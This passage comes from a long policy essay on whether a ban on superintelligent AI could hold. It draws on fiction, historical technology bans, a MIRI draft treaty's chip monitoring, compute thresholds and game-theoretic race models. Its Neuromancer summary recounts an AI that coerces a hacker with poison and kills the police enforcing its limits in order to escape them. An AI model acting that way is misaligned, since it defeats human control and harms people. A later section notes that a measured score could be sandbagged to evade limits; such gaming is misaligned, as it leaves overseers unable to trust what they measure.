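Their administrator, Eric Langhorne, makes the arrangement permanent. He alters the colonists' memories while they are in suspended animation, so that they wake believing he is an archangel, and he founds a church that forbids any source of power beyond wind, water and muscle. When some of the other leaders object, he destroys their settlement with an orbital weapon that stays in place long after he dies.

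Langhorne's method makes obedience much more secure, because colonists who have never heard of electricity can't argue for bringing it back. It also destroys the ban's exit. Someone has to know what the danger was in order to notice that it has passed, and within a few generations the church's own leaders have no idea. Designers of any very long conditional ban would face a milder form of this problem. A simple sacred rule is easier to hand down than a technical reason, but a society that remembers only the rule has a permanent ban, whatever the founders intended. (Langhorne's version also fails Bostrom's fourth condition outright, because it depends on mind control.)

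Roughly eight centuries later, an android carrying the memories of a dead officer wakes in a hidden cave with a store of the old knowledge. She disguises herself as a man and helps one kingdom to innovate. Much of what she introduces at first, including Arabic numerals and better guns, is allowed because the rule restricts sources of power. The church still eventually goes to war over these innovations.

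### Neuromancer: a ban with police

In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), companies can legally own AIs, but the law forbids an AI from increasing its own intelligence beyond a set limit. An international force, the Turing police, watches for this, and every AI has a built-in device that can destroy it. Of the four fictional bans, this is the closest to what current campaigners want, because it keeps ordinary AI legal and has a specialist agency police the most capable systems.

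The ban fails within the novel. An AI called Wintermute wants to merge with another AI and become something much greater, because one of its owners designed it to want that. It can't remove its own restraints, and someone has to speak a password that it is built never to know, so it recruits people. It pays for surgery to repair the damaged nerves of a hacker named Case, and has the surgeons leave sacs of poison in his arteries that will dissolve if he doesn't finish the job. The Turing police arrest Case, but Wintermute kills the three officers by taking over machines at the resort where they are holding him, and the merger goes ahead.

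The police had the legal authority and the right suspect, but the law let companies run systems just below the limit, and such a system was already clever enough to help break that limit. Herbert's empire forbids much simpler machines, so its authorities never face an opponent like Wintermute, but it also goes without nearly everything computers can do. Any ban that permits some AI has to set its limit between these two, and the more capable the AI it allows, the more it depends on enforcers who can outwit that AI.

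### How far to trust the stories

All of these bans break or weaken, but that doesn't tell us how often real bans would fail. A writer who invents a ban needs something to test it, because a thousand years in which nobody builds anything would make a dull story.

Fiction can also be biased the other way. Inquirer's *Dune's Butlerian Jihad and the future of AI* (2026) attributes the missing computers to Herbert's wish to tell a human story without technical detail getting in the way. If that is right, the ban's ten-thousand-year survival is a premise of the story. Herbert wanted an empire without computers, so he wrote that the commandment had held, and he did not have to work out how it survived every war and change of dynasty.

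Details such as the mangle and the poison sacs also mislead because they make a story easier to believe, even though each added detail makes that exact course of events less likely.

Readers can take from the novels a set of mechanisms to check by other means. A ban based on a cut-off date will include harmless machines, which follows from the rule itself. Ordinary economics explains why a scarce substitute gives its owner power. But in Erewhon, Butler simply asserts that people can recover forbidden knowledge and leave it unused for 200 years, and only real cases could support that claim.

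### "Butlerian Jihad" in the AI debate

Many readers take the name of Herbert's crusade as a nod to Samuel Butler, although the prequels trace it to a heroine called Serena Butler. People now use the name for almost any strong resistance to AI. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, linked to it under the question "How to combat?" in his slides *We need the Asilomar Conference for AI*, next to a milder suggestion of more research. The newsletter *Dune's Butlerian Jihad and Our Own* connects it with news of growing hesitancy about AI. Hoel used it in the title of his essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, where one commenter wanted a pause "not forever, just for a few centuries". Herbert's commandment has no such limit, so it is hard to tell from the name alone how long someone who uses it wants a ban to last.

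Opponents also use the Butlerian Jihad. In The Blaze's *Against the Butlerian Jihad!*, James Poulos argues that sacred wars have killed millions in the West over the past 500 years and produced ever stronger weapons. He says people should freely choose to turn the machines off instead of fighting a holy war against them. Poulos gives most weight to humanity burning the Earth to a husk to defeat the machines, which comes from the prequels. But in Herbert's own appendix to *Dune*, religious leaders meet on an island on Earth after the crusade.

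The objection to holy war doesn't depend on that detail, and Herbert would probably have shared it. In his appendix, billions die in religious violence, and in *Dune Messiah* Paul's own jihad has killed 61 billion people. Most people who borrow the phrase for AI presumably want the commandment without a holy war, but in Herbert's history the war came first. Another of Hoel's readers concluded that real people would also refuse to adopt such a rule until they were fairly sure of the danger, and with superintelligence that might be too late.

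## Have societies ever given up a powerful technology, and did it last?

Governments and scientists have sometimes given up a technology they could have used, and in two cases the restraint lasted about two centuries. But they usually gave up less than popular accounts suggest, and none gave up anything as widely useful as advanced AI.

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with AGI, describes the environmental writer Bill McKibben's call for an end to AGI research. McKibben cited two precedents, saying that China renounced seafaring in the 1400s and Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s. Historians' accounts of both cases differ from his.

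### Guns in Japan

According to tradition, Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, during a long period of civil war. Japanese smiths were copying them within two years, and by the 1590s gunners made up about 30% of Japanese forces. The Tokugawa family won the wars and ruled as shoguns from 1603 until the 1860s.

*Giving Up the Gun* (1979), by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, made Japan's abandonment of firearms famous. In Perrin's account, the Japanese stopped using guns after 1637 and went back to the sword for more than 200 years, partly because samurai despised a weapon that let peasants kill their social superiors.

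Japanese historians have rejected the claim that Japan gave up guns since the 1980s, as Enomoto (2018) explains in *Giving Up the Gun?*. Villagers kept guns throughout the Tokugawa period, and often had more of them than the warriors did. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants owned over 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors had 200. After a large uprising in 1637–38, the lord of one rebel area confiscated 324 guns from the survivors, but his replacement returned them the next year. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) cites an estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation. Farmers used them to scare boar and deer away from crops, and samurai studied marksmanship as a martial art.

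The Japanese mostly gave up fighting with guns and improving them. In 1607 the shogunate named one town as the authorised centre of gun-making. It later paid the smiths there a stipend whether or not they made any guns, so that they would not look for other buyers. Output in Sakai, another gun-making town, fell from 3,883 guns in 1653 to 500 a year or fewer by about 1700. The Japanese knew of the flintlock, a better design, from 1643, but it never spread. Enomoto describes an unwritten understanding that lords and villagers would not shoot at each other. Villagers who took guns to a protest fired them as signals.

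The most likely defectors were the regional lords, some of them old enemies of the Tokugawa. The shogunate made them travel regularly to the capital, at ruinous expense, and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. lupusyonderboy's *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* quotes the writer Astroth, who adds that the arrangement was stable because the shogunate had no need to make guns once the lords could not get them. This depended on one government being able to watch every rival.

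Japan's shogunate could not monitor the Americans, whose warships arrived in 1853. By then it was too weak to rearm the country on its own and had to let the lords do it. Some of those lords overthrew the shogunate in 1868.

The way the Japanese case ended is less discouraging than it looks, because a worldwide ban on AI would have no foreign fleet outside it. The hostage-taking that helped sustain the Japanese case is more discouraging, since few people would accept it as part of an AI treaty. A secret laboratory could also bring an AI ban to an end, as the American ships did in Japan.

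### China's great fleets

Ming China sent seven expeditions into the Indian Ocean under the admiral Zheng He between 1405 and 1433, then stopped sending them. The first had 317 ships, and each expedition carried between 20,000 and 32,000 men, according to Macmillan's *Zheng He's Voyages*.

Historians usually blame the end of Zheng He's voyages on their cost, or on the need to face the Mongols in the north. Siu (2023) argues in *The Cessation of Zheng He's Voyages and the Beginning of Private Sailings* that the deeper cause was a fight over who controlled the money. To equip the fleets, the Yongle emperor let his eunuchs draw on the treasuries he shared with the government, and he kept the income from the trade for his own projects. The officials who ran the empire had to find the money and got almost none of it back.

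Court politics helps explain why the voyages stopped and restarted so often, since cost alone would not. Yongle suspended them in 1421, after lightning burned down his new palace halls and he asked his officials for criticism. He revived them in 1424 but died that year, and his son, who owed the throne to the officials, cancelled them. The next emperor sent out a last fleet once the minister who had most opposed the voyages was dead. When the throne passed to an eight-year-old in 1435, the officials took the opportunity to abolish the post in charge of sea-going ships, break up the ships or rebuild them as boats that could not sail the deep sea, and cancel most orders for export goods such as silk and porcelain. They also put the emperor on a fixed allowance so that he could not use the treasury to fund another fleet. Some later emperors tried to revive the voyages, but all failed.

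Besides forbidding the voyages, the officials got rid of the ships, the supplies and the budget, and they had a lasting interest in preventing their return. Designers of an AI ban could learn from this, but the officials weren't afraid of ships, so the case provides little evidence about whether fear of a technology can sustain a ban.

The Chinese kept going to sea after the Ming state fleets were gone. The dynasty had long forbidden private voyages overseas, but smugglers took over the trade, often with the help of local officials. In 1449 a rebel leader with more than 300 ships laid siege to Guangzhou. The court legalized private overseas trade in 1567, after failing for over a century to stop it.

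### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He warned that such weapons might cause global epidemics. The country also had nuclear weapons, so it could do without biological ones. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975.

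Bill Joy admired the Biological Weapons Convention as a model, but it had no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention while starting a massive expansion of its weapons programme, which continued at least into the 1990s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Ken Alibek, a former senior manager who wrote about the programme in his memoir *Biohazard*, described a network of more than forty sites. The Federation put the peak workforce at between 25,000 and 32,000 people. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, nominally a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines, which was excellent cover because about half its staff really did work on cures and antidotes.

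In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments began to grasp the scale of the Soviet programme only in 1989, when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. The Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention 17 years earlier, and tens of thousands of people could have revealed the programme during that time.

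Without inspections, a country that obeyed the treaty also couldn't prove it. Soviet officials seem to have raised anthrax production because they wrongly believed the Americans were still making it, according to *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012). American intelligence may have encouraged this belief by spreading false stories about a secret US programme.

The convention has still achieved something. The American programme ended, most countries appear to comply, and hardly any government would now openly say it wants such weapons. But in recent years the US State Department has concluded that Russia and North Korea maintain offensive programmes.

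### Cloning and gene-edited babies

In 1997 Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult sheep's cell. Dozens of countries then outlawed human cloning, and nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person. This restraint has been easy to maintain because cloning a mammal still fails far more often than it succeeds, and fertility clinics can offer most couples better options.

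Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that later generations inherit, is a harder test. CRISPR, a tool that came into use after 2012, made it much easier to do. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to create edited children until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad social agreement. They could not enforce this, though many countries had rules against the practice. The declaration took the form of a conditional ban, with nearly the same two conditions as the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

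It held for less than three years, until the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos his team had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born the following year. The procedure met no real medical need, since clinics already had ways to stop a father with HIV from infecting his child. Several foreign scientists had known of the plan and had not raised a public alarm. He Jiankui also defended his work by citing a 2017 report by the US National Academies, which had listed conditions under which such editing might one day be acceptable. This supports one objection to conditional bans, which is that once conditions are set, someone will claim to have met them.

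Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China then made it a crime to implant edited embryos. But there is still no binding worldwide ban. In 2019 a group of scientists and ethicists called for a moratorium of perhaps five years, and in 2025 three professional bodies called for a ten-year moratorium. By then American start-ups were raising money to research embryo editing.

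The bans on germ weapons and on edited babies both survived serious violations because the violations did limited damage. Soviet anthrax mostly stayed in storage, and the three children born with edited genes were no danger to anyone. A ban on superintelligence might not get a second chance after a serious violation, so a compliance record that would be decent for a weapons treaty would not be good enough.

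### The projects nobody remembers

Famous cases may give a false idea of how often restraint works, because a weapon that a committee quietly dropped may leave much less evidence than one that armies used. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, has tried to correct for this by collecting forgotten cases, and has a list of about 160 candidates. *Paths Untaken*, his 2022 essay on Verfassungsblog, argues that people underestimate how common restraint has been because the evidence is faint and because they assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

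Societies have sometimes abandoned a powerful technology or chosen not to build it. The physicist Edward Teller wanted to design a ten-gigaton bomb, roughly 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Three countries gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon, even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. People in England went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

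But a list like this can make restraint look more common than it was. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as risky, and a Soviet forerunner of the internet never got through committee. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to buyers who found petrol cars more manly, but a simpler explanation is that batteries could not compete with petrol. He also includes a 250-year Tokugawa ban on firearms, which the village gun counts contradict. Maas himself says many of the cases need further study. Even a perfect list of successes would not give a success rate, because nobody has a matching list of failed attempts at restraint.

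In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended a ten-year AI programme to develop thinking machines and moved the money to more practical computing, but other researchers continued to work on AI.

Teller's ten-gigaton bomb is perhaps the closest case in form to a ban on superintelligence, since governments never built it but kept their smaller bombs. However, it would have given its owner little that smaller bombs did not, whereas a more capable AI can usually do more work and win more customers.

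Maas thinks the historical record should make people somewhat less pessimistic about restraint, but he finds that several conditions that helped in the past are weak or missing for AI. Restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to build and made no money along the way, when a single institution controlled it, and when the public disliked it.

### Has anyone given up a general technology?

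Sotala and Yampolskiy are much more pessimistic. They found no precedent for permanently giving up a general technology with many uses, and no theoretical reason to expect it in future, so they did not consider relinquishment a viable response to AGI. They answer McKibben's historical examples by pointing out that Japan fought in the Second World War and that China now has a navy. This is a fair criticism of any permanent ban, though not of a temporary one.

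McKibben also mentioned the pesticide DDT, genetically modified crops and CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer that DDT and CFCs had reasonable substitutes, whereas AGI probably does not, and that modified crops are common in the United States. They also report an objection from the sociologist James Hughes to the comparison with biological weapons. No country gave up vaccines or the rest of peaceful biotechnology along with the weapons, and he thought AGI research would have no such clear line between its safe and dangerous parts.

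It is hard to find a counterexample to their claim. Even nuclear power in the United States, where construction nearly stopped for decades, went on supplying electricity. But general technologies are few, and nobody has seriously tried to abolish steam engines or electricity worldwide, so the missing precedent is partly a missing attempt. (That people never wanted to try is, of course, evidence of a sort.)

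The claim is also a weaker objection to a ban that leaves most AI legal. Less capable systems might substitute for superintelligence as newer refrigerants did for CFCs, providing most of the benefit at much less risk. Whether that would satisfy people depends on how much a superintelligence could do that those systems couldn't.

### Where AI falls

| Case | How long it lasted | Military value | Commercial value | Ease of detecting a breach |
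|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in Japan (use in war, and new designs) | About 215 years, 1638–1853 | High, but no enemy was near | Low | Fairly easy in gun-making towns, hard in villages |
| China's state voyages | About 210 years, from 1433 to the dynasty's fall in 1644 | Moderate | High for merchants | Easy for a state fleet, hard for smugglers |
| Biological weapons | Since 1975, with major violations from the start | Uncertain | Almost none for the weapons, high for related research | Hard |
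| Human cloning | Since the late 1990s | None | Low | Hard before a birth |
| Heritable gene editing | Just under three years before the first known breach | None | Low so far | Hard before a birth |
| Advanced AI | No ban yet | Very high | Very high | Fairly easy while training needs huge data centres |

High military value does not rule out restraint. Most governments that considered nuclear weapons decided against them, though the strongest powers kept theirs, and AI's strongest developers are in the United States and China. AI differs more in its commercial value. Chinese overseas trade is the most profitable activity in the table, and the ban on it was also the most widely evaded, with local officials among the smugglers. A ban on AI would have to withstand military and commercial pressure at the same time, and none of these cases shows a ban doing that.

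Detection is the factor that most favours a ban on advanced AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy cited the view that AGI would be much easier to develop in secret than nuclear weapons, but noted that leading research usually takes investments large enough to notice. So far the second point has held up better, since the data centres that train the strongest models are hard to hide, more like a fleet of 317 ships than a vaccine factory with a hidden purpose.

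History offers very little evidence about how long a ban could last. A few organisations, such as the papacy, have lasted far longer than any case in the table, but that is evidence about organisations rather than bans. Bostrom's chosen plateau has to last for tens of thousands of years, and reaching the first ten thousand would take more than 46 consecutive periods as long as Japan's.

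## How could a ban be enforced in every country?

Bostrom's second condition for a chosen plateau is worldwide reach. For the first few decades, meeting it would mostly mean tracking computer chips. The most detailed plan for this is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. The ban it describes is conditional, but a permanent one would need at least as much monitoring and enforcement.

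### The MIRI draft, step by step

The United States and China would lead the coalition. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only American developers stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next-closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. So other countries have to join, and the draft gives them a reason to do so, because only members could go on buying and using AI chips, under supervision.

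The main rule would cap training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, at 10^24. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. Below 10^22, anyone could train a model without approval. The cap is low compared with the roughly 3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, and with the 10^25 threshold at which the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would start.

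Governments could enforce a ban by tracking AI chips, since outsiders can't easily see a training run. Under the draft, anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI processors would have to keep it in a declared facility. Inspectors would use cameras, power readings and repeat runs of declared work to check what the chips were doing. Owners could still run existing AI systems on them. Governments would search for undeclared chips through sales records, satellite images, electricity use, interviews with technicians and sting operations.

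Larger clusters would be easier to find. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find every site with more than 10,000 H100 chips on the first day, and those with more than 100 by day 100. They expect sites with 17 to 100 chips to take two years, although their own treaty text allows only 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and draw roughly 11 kilowatts, about as much as four or five electric ovens. Smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

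New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could count AI chips as they left the factory.

Members would also stop research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered clusters, and better AI chips and ways of making them. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they worked, and whistleblowers could claim asylum. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, few enough for intelligence agencies to follow, but they think millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

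If a country or company broke the rules, members would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. A country could leave the agreement with a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters. Members could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence.

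The draft's central weakness is that an inspection of a suspected secret site needs the consent of every member of the governing council, which at first means the United States and China. Either could veto an inspection of itself, much as the Soviet Union could use its Security Council veto to block action against its germ-weapons programme. Routine inspections of declared sites would continue, and each country would still have its spies and satellites. But neither is likely to bomb a nuclear-armed rival's data centres, so the draft's harshest penalties would mainly deter weaker countries, and the United States and China would comply only while each preferred the ban to a race.

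### What sixteen chips can do

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, and in practice a training run might get half of that, or 5 × 10^14. Sixteen of them therefore manage 8 × 10^15 a second. At that speed 10^22 operations take 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks, and 10^24 take about four years. (Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days and two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which the chips do twice as fast.)

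Someone cheating with 16 chips in a garage could train a small model quickly but would need four years to reach the forbidden range. In that time chips fail, and someone may reveal the project. A hundred such garages working together would need two weeks, if they could coordinate. The draft therefore treats chips as one cluster when fast connections link them or when they share a job, wherever they are, and it bans research into training over slow connections.

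### How better algorithms erode the limit

A compute threshold limits capability only indirectly, and it becomes less effective each year as researchers find ways to reach the same performance with less training compute. Epoch AI estimates these gains by comparing leading models' capabilities with the compute their developers used, then separating the effect of extra compute from that of better software. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. Scher and colleagues rely on this estimate, and Genewein and colleagues used the same factor for algorithms in 2026.

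If that rate continued for ten years, the requirement would fall by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000, and a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 1.7 × 10^19. A single good gaming card, which can do roughly 10^14 operations a second, would finish in two days.

The rule about 16 chips would fail much sooner. A model that takes 16 chips four years to train would take them about five months after two years of progress, and 18 days after four years. A few months later, training the same model would take fewer than 10^22 operations, so anyone could do it legally without telling an inspector.

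Models trained with more than 10^24 operations are already in public use, so that figure is not itself the danger point. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, but if the amount needed falls threefold each year, each extra factor of ten adds only 2.1 years. At that rate, a superintelligence that would take 10^28 operations to train with today's methods would take 10^24 in a little over eight years, and after about 18 years the gaming card could train it in two days.

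The research ban is meant to slow this down. If it made progress ten times slower, the requirement would fall threefold a decade instead of threefold a year, and the gaming card would reach today's 10^24 model after a century. That might be long enough for a conditional ban, but it would only delay the problem for a permanent one.

Nobody has shown that a research ban could slow progress tenfold. Besides the steady improvement, Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps. By their account, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of compute at once. They also worry that another approach to AI might need far fewer chips. Discoveries in permitted fields, such as statistics and neuroscience, could still advance AI.

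However, the threefold rate may overstate progress on small machines. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the past gain came from methods that help most at very large scale, and that small models had improved far more slowly than people assumed. If that continues, each discovery would help a garage setup less than a data centre, and the 16-chip limit would last longer than the arithmetic above implies.

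The decline must also stop somewhere, since every algorithm needs some computation to learn a difficult skill. A permanent ban depends heavily on how high that minimum is.

| Least compute a dangerous AI could ever need | Time on 16 H100s | Time on one chip at 10^14 operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 400 years | 32,000 years |
| 10^24 | 4 years | 320 years |
| 10^22 | 2 weeks | 3 years |
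| 10^20 | 3.5 hours | 12 days |

With a floor at 10^26, inspectors could enforce the ban indefinitely by monitoring data centres, as long as the chips in private hands didn't get much faster. With a floor at 10^22, they would have to stop private citizens from owning even one H100. To make a run of that size take ten years, they would have to limit everyone to about a sixteenth of an H100, less than many gaming computers have today.

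The human brain hints that a superintelligence might be trained with no more computation than the draft's ceiling allows. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2020) judged that 10^15 operations a second is more likely than not to be enough. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so by that estimate a person reaches adult competence on around 10^24 operations, the same as the ceiling. This leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain, and a superintelligence might need much more. But Carlsmith's estimate is very uncertain in both directions, and nothing suggests that the brain is the most efficient learner possible. Scher and colleagues similarly note that current AI needs far more data than people do, so better methods probably exist.

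They write that if algorithms keep improving at the present rate, "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous", and watching data centres would no longer be enough. They don't know whether anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. Their draft therefore works only as long as the research ban holds, or if the minimum computing power needed for dangerous AI turns out to be high. Otherwise, enforcing a permanent ban would mean surveillance of individuals.

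### Which machines would the ban cover?

The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond people that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test a machine for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who trains AI above the compute threshold without permission is trying to build superintelligence. In practice, the threshold therefore replaces the definition in the treaty's first article.

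A threshold on new training does not cover systems that already exist, and the draft would let their owners keep them. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and had published the weights of many of them. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A government could order a company to delete a private model, but it could not find every copy of a public one. Scher and colleagues accept this and restrict old models only by capping further training at 10^23 operations.

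That lower cap is harder to enforce than the main one. Sixteen H100s would reach it in under five months but would need four years to reach 10^24. Cheats would therefore do better to improve a downloaded model in secret than to train a new one, and they would have a better starting point if companies had published stronger models before the ban. Sixteen H100s also have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold a model with a trillion weights at 8-bit precision, so an undeclared cluster could run a very large model, though not thousands of copies at once.

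Scher and colleagues were willing to leave existing models in use because, as of August 2025, they didn't think those models could do much to advance research towards superintelligence. If a model can do that research, running it is dangerous too, and checking what people ask a model to do is far more intrusive than checking whether they are training a new one. Their assumption already looks doubtful, since models that can solve open problems in physics may also be able to find better training methods.

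A treaty with a low enough threshold would require the destruction of today's strongest systems, and so might the Sanders–Casar bill if its broad definition were read strictly. Companies would probably obey an order to delete their private models, and losing them would set back anyone who hoped to build on them. But copies of public models would survive on hard drives in many countries. A treaty could make it illegal to run them on large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring, but the best public model at the time of signing would remain available to anyone willing to hide a copy. Each release of a stronger public model permanently raises the level of AI that would survive a ban, which is a strong practical reason to start any ban early.

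### Limiting perplexity instead of compute

In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed drawing lines differently, with "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal pointed to perplexity as a measure, which OpenAI's chief scientist had argued for eight days earlier.

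Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. As the model reads a passage, it assigns a probability to each piece of text that actually comes next. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If the probabilities were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean would be 1/4 and the perplexity would be 4, the same as if the model had picked at random from four options each time. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

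In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that better prediction underlies most of what modern AI can do, and that other techniques mostly harness the intelligence it produces. He published OpenAI's figures so that other companies could compare theirs.

Perplexity is an attractive basis for a ban because better algorithms don't erode a perplexity limit the way they erode a compute threshold. A developer who learned to reach a prohibited perplexity with a hundredth of the compute could fall far below a compute threshold but would still violate the perplexity limit. One commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred perplexity to compute for this reason. Developers also measure loss throughout training, so an inspector could stop a run when it reached the limit. But the inspector would have to know about the run, so governments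 would still need to track the chips.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published his company's figures too. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he raised three objections to using loss as a limit.

The measure misses much of what makes models capable because it applies only to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for tasks such as solving science problems or writing working code, and none of that progress shows up in the loss from the first stage.

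Developers could also cheat on the test by making a model look worse than it is, so that it stays within the limit. This is much easier than getting a low score, which requires a model that predicts well. For instance, a company could leave out of the training data some of the kinds of text that the inspectors use for the test.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on the first stage would push companies to put more effort into the second. A perplexity limit might then change how companies build AI but slow it less than supporters hope.

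Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* roughly measures the gap by comparing public models whose underlying predictors were equally good. Later models still scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and their scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best public models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that held under a limit, progress that would otherwise take ten years would take about 19. Ivanov doubts that the result carries over neatly to private models, or to a world where companies had no other way to improve. Even so, a permanent ban that limited only perplexity would let capabilities start rising almost at once, so regulators would also need to limit reinforcement learning.

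OpenAI proposed limits that are meant to move, not a ban, and Altman and Brockman called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary under the same title, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a bit harsh, since a limit that moves only after a real demonstration of safety is a kind of conditional ban. But the proposal is about how much smarter AI should get once it is already smarter than people, so it would begin roughly where a ban on superintelligence has already failed.

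### Would governments join?

Scher and colleagues concede that no government is ready to sign anything like their draft. *AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, describes the wider problem. It identifies four ways humanity might survive AI. A scientific barrier might prevent powerful AI, people might ban the research, powerful AI might have goals that don't lead it to destroy us, or we might reliably detect and disable any AI whose goals would. The paper calls the ban a "cultural plateau". Such a ban is hard to achieve because people disagree about whether AI threatens humanity, whoever keeps building it stands to gain money and power, and rivals may each prefer to continue even if they would all be safer stopping.

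Since humanity needs only one of the four to work, a ban can be very valuable even if it is unlikely to succeed. If each had a 90% chance of failing given that the others had failed, the chance that all four failed would be 0.9^4, or 66%. Raising the ban's chance of success to 50% would cut that to 36%.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to ask when a selfish state would stop developing advanced AI. They challenge the idea that governments must always prefer to continue. Two of the seven researchers, Anthony Aguirre and Risto Uuk, work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, but the model is simple enough for anyone to check.

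In this model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both. A state that pauses avoids this risk but moves more slowly. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so if W is 1 the loser gets nothing. In a catastrophe, both states lose C, which can be greater than 1. The parameter σ represents uncertainty about the technology. When σ is small, the slightly faster state is almost certain to win.

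If two evenly matched states both pause, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, each has a half chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. A state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning to 82%, but its expected payoff is then 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). That is better than 0.5 only if C is below about 1.6, so neither state gains by breaking a joint pause if both think catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If its rival races, a state does better by pausing than by racing only if C is much higher, above 8.9.

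The formulas in the paper's appendix give these thresholds for evenly matched states:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Cost of catastrophe at which a joint pause is stable | Cost at which a state should pause even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the lower threshold, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Above the higher one, both pause, which they call Safe Harmony. Between the two, each state will pause if it believes the other will, and race otherwise. They call this Trust, and it is where inspections matter most. When one state is well ahead, Subversion is also possible, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. With W at 1, σ at 0.1 and a leader that would win 88% of the time if both paused, Subversion occurs when C is between about 1.4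 and 3.6.

The outcome depends on how bad governments believe the catastrophe would be and how likely they think it is, even if a C of 1.6 seems small when the catastrophe might be human extinction. The model assumes that both governments accept the 15% figure. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing open letters, polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. Some of that evidence is weaker now. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and he came close to stating that W equals 1 when he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

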